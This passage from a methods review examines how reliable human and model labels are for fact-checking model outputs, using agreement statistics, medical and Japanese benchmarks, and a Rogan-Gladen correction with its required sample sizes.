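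Suppose two people each label 90 of 100 claims true and agree on 90 of the 100. Under kappa, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the score is only 0.44. Under AC1, chance agreement is 0.18, so the score is 0.88. If each person had labelled 50 claims true and they had still agreed on 90, both scores would be 0.80. Agreement scores are therefore not directly comparable across different statistics or across texts with different shares of true claims.

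| Study | Labels compared | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Claims in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali | Kappa | 0.80, 0.73 and 0.80 |
| Huang and colleagues | Faults in claims from three medical answers | Overall agreement score | 0.68 |
| Munnangi and colleagues | Whether one clinical text follows from another | Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 |
| Iqbal and colleagues | 64 snippets, correct in general | Fleiss' kappa | 0.66 |
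| Iqbal and colleagues | The same snippets, correct for the patient | Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 |
| Kim and colleagues | 972 medical statements, true or false | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.51 |
| Chung and colleagues | Atomic claims from Llama's hospital summaries | Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 |
| Chung and colleagues | Atomic claims from doctors' hospital summaries | Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 |

The two Bengali speakers agreed with each other as closely as the two Spanish speakers did, but with only one pair per language, either figure could be high or low by luck. Among the six MedSNIP annotators, kappa for the general label ranged from 0.39 to 0.95 depending on which two were compared.

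The MedSNIP annotators could also see doctors' verdicts on the atomic claims, which probably raised their agreement. The MedScore figure of 0.68 concerns how well the extractor worked, not whether the claims were true.

### The doctors' labels behind MedSNIP

MedSNIP's verdicts on atomic claims come from Kim and colleagues. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answer 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases, each with and without retrieved medical texts. GPT-4o split the 800 answers into statements and removed the statements with nothing to check, which left 15,970.

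Eighteen medical experts produced 80,502 labels in four tasks. Nine of them, all residents or clinical fellows, labelled the statements true or false and checked whether the answers were complete. The others worked on the retrieved passages and the models' references.

| Task | Labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Match a model's reference to a retrieved passage | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Decide whether a passage supports an essential statement | 30,800 | 0.76 |
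| Decide whether an answer includes an essential statement | 7,700 | 0.74 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 15,970 | 0.51 |

The doctors agreed with each other more when they compared two texts than when they judged whether claims were true. Some of this difference may come from how common each label was, but Kim and colleagues also point out that clinicians differ in knowledge and experience.

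The passage labels test the retriever separately. Only 22% of the retrieved passages even partly supported an essential statement, and for 31% of the questions no passage did. A judge that relied on this retriever would often have no evidence for a true medical claim.

Only 972 of the 15,970 true-or-false labels have a second opinion. The same doctor labelled all four answers to a question to make comparisons between models fairer. A strict doctor would lower every model's score on that question, which should change the ranking little, but the percentages still depend on who did the labelling.

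About 8% of the statements in MedSNIP's part of the data are false. If the same was true of the 972 statements, an alpha of 0.51 means that the doctors agreed on about 93% of them. But of the statements that at least one doctor labelled false, both would have labelled only about 38% false.

By the same rough calculation, one doctor scored against another would have an F1 of about 0.55 for finding false statements. GPT-5.4 reached 0.475 on MedSNIP's atomic claims when it had the question and the full answer. That is much closer to what a doctor might achieve than to a perfect score of 1. Because doctors disagree this much, small differences between medical judges' scores may reflect whose labels the researchers used.

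### VeriFact compared with clinicians

Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label every statement in their test of VeriFact, the system that checks summaries against a patient's record. Labelling the original 13,290 statements took 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes per statement for all three labels. The majority verdict became the final label, and extra doctors settled the 478 statements that had no majority.

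| Statements from Llama's summaries | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but their comparison is biased in VeriFact's favour. Clinicians are compared with each other, so a mistake by either one can make a pair disagree, while VeriFact is compared with final labels from which many individual mistakes have already been removed.

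If clinicians make mistakes independently and choose between two labels, 88.5% agreement between pairs on claims would mean each clinician is right about 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For whole sentences, the estimate for each clinician is about 92%, roughly the same as VeriFact's. A fairer test would compare both VeriFact and each clinician with a majority vote of other clinicians.

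The clinicians also agreed less often about problematic claims than their overall agreement suggests. When at least one of them labeled an atomic claim from Llama's summaries "not supported", agreement was only 34.0%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because this selection leaves out the claims that all three accepted. If one clinician objects and two don't, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. The result therefore suggests that the three clinicians seldom all objected to the same claim, so the labels are least certain for possibly unsupported claims, which are the most important to label correctly.

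### Japanese claims with fixed sources and dates

Niwa and colleagues built their test from 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Eleven models produced 170 answers containing 1,913 usable claims. The annotators could use only approved websites, such as those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and companies. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict. Each label has a date because 46% of the questions have answers that can change.

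Labelling cost about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, who spent around three minutes each. They found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 that the evidence didn't settle. The remaining 175 were opinions or otherwise impossible to check. Factual precision is 53% if unsettled claims count as failures, as in FActScore, and 79% if the score leaves them out.

Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passages the original annotators had selected, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. This shows that people interpret the same evidence consistently, but it doesn't test whether the original annotators chose the right evidence.

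The researchers then tested six judges, including four open Japanese models. The table gives macro-F1.

| What the judge read with the claim | Open Japanese models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage the annotators quoted | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
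| The quoted passage, the date, the question and the full answer | 0.33–0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The open models did almost as well as the commercial ones when they had the right passage, but fell behind when they had to find it among several pages. A test that supplies only the right passage would therefore make a weak judge look suitable for a real pipeline.

The last row shows a risk of giving the judge the full answer. This helped GPT-5.4 with medical claims, but the open Japanese models seemed to treat the answer as evidence for its own claims. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims supported when given the quoted passage, and 93% when also given the question and answer, despite instructions not to use the answer as evidence.

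The annotators also marked whether each claim answered the question directly or only added related information. All six judges were less accurate on the direct answers. With the longer extract, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but it judged only 67.0% of the direct answers correctly, compared with 77.0% of the supplementary claims. Average accuracy can therefore overstate how well a judge checks the claims that answer the user's question.

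### Correcting a score with known error rates

Human labels can also correct a score. Researchers need to know the pipeline's sensitivity, the share of true claims it accepts, and its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects. The observed score combines the true claims it accepts with the false ones it fails to reject, so researchers can work backwards to the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

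Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic way to estimate how common something is when measurements contain errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from model judges.

In Vu and colleagues' tests, the pipeline with eight Wikipedia passages scored Gemini Pro's Bengali biographies at 43.8%. The next table shows that score corrected using the pipeline's error rates in each of the three languages.

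| Language of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected Bengali score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.527 | 0.967 | 82% |
| Arabic | 0.746 | 0.855 | 49% |
| Spanish | 0.727 | 0.825 | 48% |

The Bengali rates necessarily produce the same score that people gave using the web, because the rates come from the same claims. The match therefore isn't evidence that the correction works on new answers. The Spanish and Arabic rates leave the score more than 30 points too low. Those rates come from longer Wikipedia pages, where the pipeline finds support for many more of the true claims.

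A fairer test uses the error rates from Gemini Pro's biographies to correct GPT-4's scores in the same language.

| GPT-4's biographies | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | 72.8% | 73.7% | 53.0% |
| Corrected score | 100.1% | 98.4% | 100.6% |
| People using the web | 97.3% | 90.5% | 97.5% |

The correction removes most of the error, although the Arabic result is still almost 8 points too high and two results exceed 100%. Researchers would report those two as 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the rates assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every tested model. That seems roughly true here, but researchers should check it with some labels from each new model.

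The rates also need to come from the field being scored. In a test by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected about 75% of the correct Chinese medical texts, a sensitivity of about 0.25. A correction based on biographies would not account for that. Researchers therefore need a separate correction for each combination of language, field, source and judge.

Many papers don't report both the sensitivity and the specificity that the formula requires. Munnangi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.86, measured against experts' labels. Recall is the same as sensitivity, but precision also depends on how many of the claims are true. With these figures, specificity would be 84% if half the claims were true, but only 37% if 80% were.

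The formula also can't correct extraction mistakes, and it applies only to the total, so it doesn't show which claims in an answer are false.

### How many labels a correction needs

The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain, and the formula magnifies that uncertainty when it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For DeepSeek-R1's medical results, this divisor is only about 0.16, so a change of 1 point in the observed score would move the corrected score by about 6 points.

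Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting margin of error. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% interval 10 points wide. The Bengali pipeline needs far more labels. The table applies a simplified version of the formula to the pipeline's error rates, assuming that 82% of the claims are true and that the pipeline has scored a very large number of claims.

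| Human-labelled claims | Margin of error for the corrected score |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±13 points |
| 500 | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | ±6 points |
| 2,000 | ±4 points |

If researchers scored the model using only human labels for 200 randomly chosen claims, the margin would be only about ±5 points. The correction is therefore a poor way to score one model with this pipeline. It is more useful when researchers can apply the same error rates to many models, or when the pipeline is more accurate. For example, with Google results as the source, 200 labels would give a margin of about ±7 points in Bengali.

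These margins assume that each claim is independent. Claims from one biography aren't, because a person with a short Wikipedia page will have many false negatives at once. Vu and colleagues had many claims but only 32 people per language, so the true margins are wider.

Specificity is also hard to estimate for accurate models because they make few false claims. Only 2.7% of the claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies were false, so annotators would have to label about 1,850 random claims to find 50 false ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of claim, true or false, adds most to the uncertainty. This helps only if researchers can find more false claims without changing how hard they are to detect.

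The method also assumes that annotators agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. A larger sample doesn't help if the labels are wrong. When medical labels are as uncertain as those from Kim and colleagues, researchers could apply the correction separately using each doctor's labels and report how much the result changes.

### Annotators who know both the language and the field

Most of these studies had either native speakers or specialists, but not both. Vu and colleagues paid crowdsourced native speakers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies. The medical datasets from Iqbal and colleagues and Munnangi and colleagues are only in English. In the Japanese study, medicine and health was the largest topic, with 24 of the 85 questions, but the annotators were professional labellers rather than doctors.

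Chinese is the main exception, because licensed medical professionals labelled the texts in He and colleagues' test, and students with medical backgrounds corrected the labels for Chen, Wang and colleagues' dataset. For the ten African languages in Azime and colleagues' study, translators worked from English health claims. This is practical, but it doesn't test claims that a model would write in Hausa or Twi about local treatments or health services.

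Where few people know both the language and the field, a team could divide the work. A specialist could choose the sources and write down the conditions for each recommendation, and native speakers could then compare the claims with that material. The studies offer some support for this, since both the doctors and the Japanese annotators were consistent when they compared a text with evidence they already had. People with both kinds of knowledge would still need to label a sample to find errors that neither group could notice alone.

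Even a basic correction would take native speakers and specialists a lot of time. Reducing the Bengali margin of error to ±5 points would require about 1,300 labelled claims. Doctors in Jung and colleagues' test with Cochrane reviews needed six minutes per label, and at that rate one Bengali-speaking doctor would need 130 hours. A second opinion on every claim would double that, and Bengali legal answers would need a new set of labels from lawyers.
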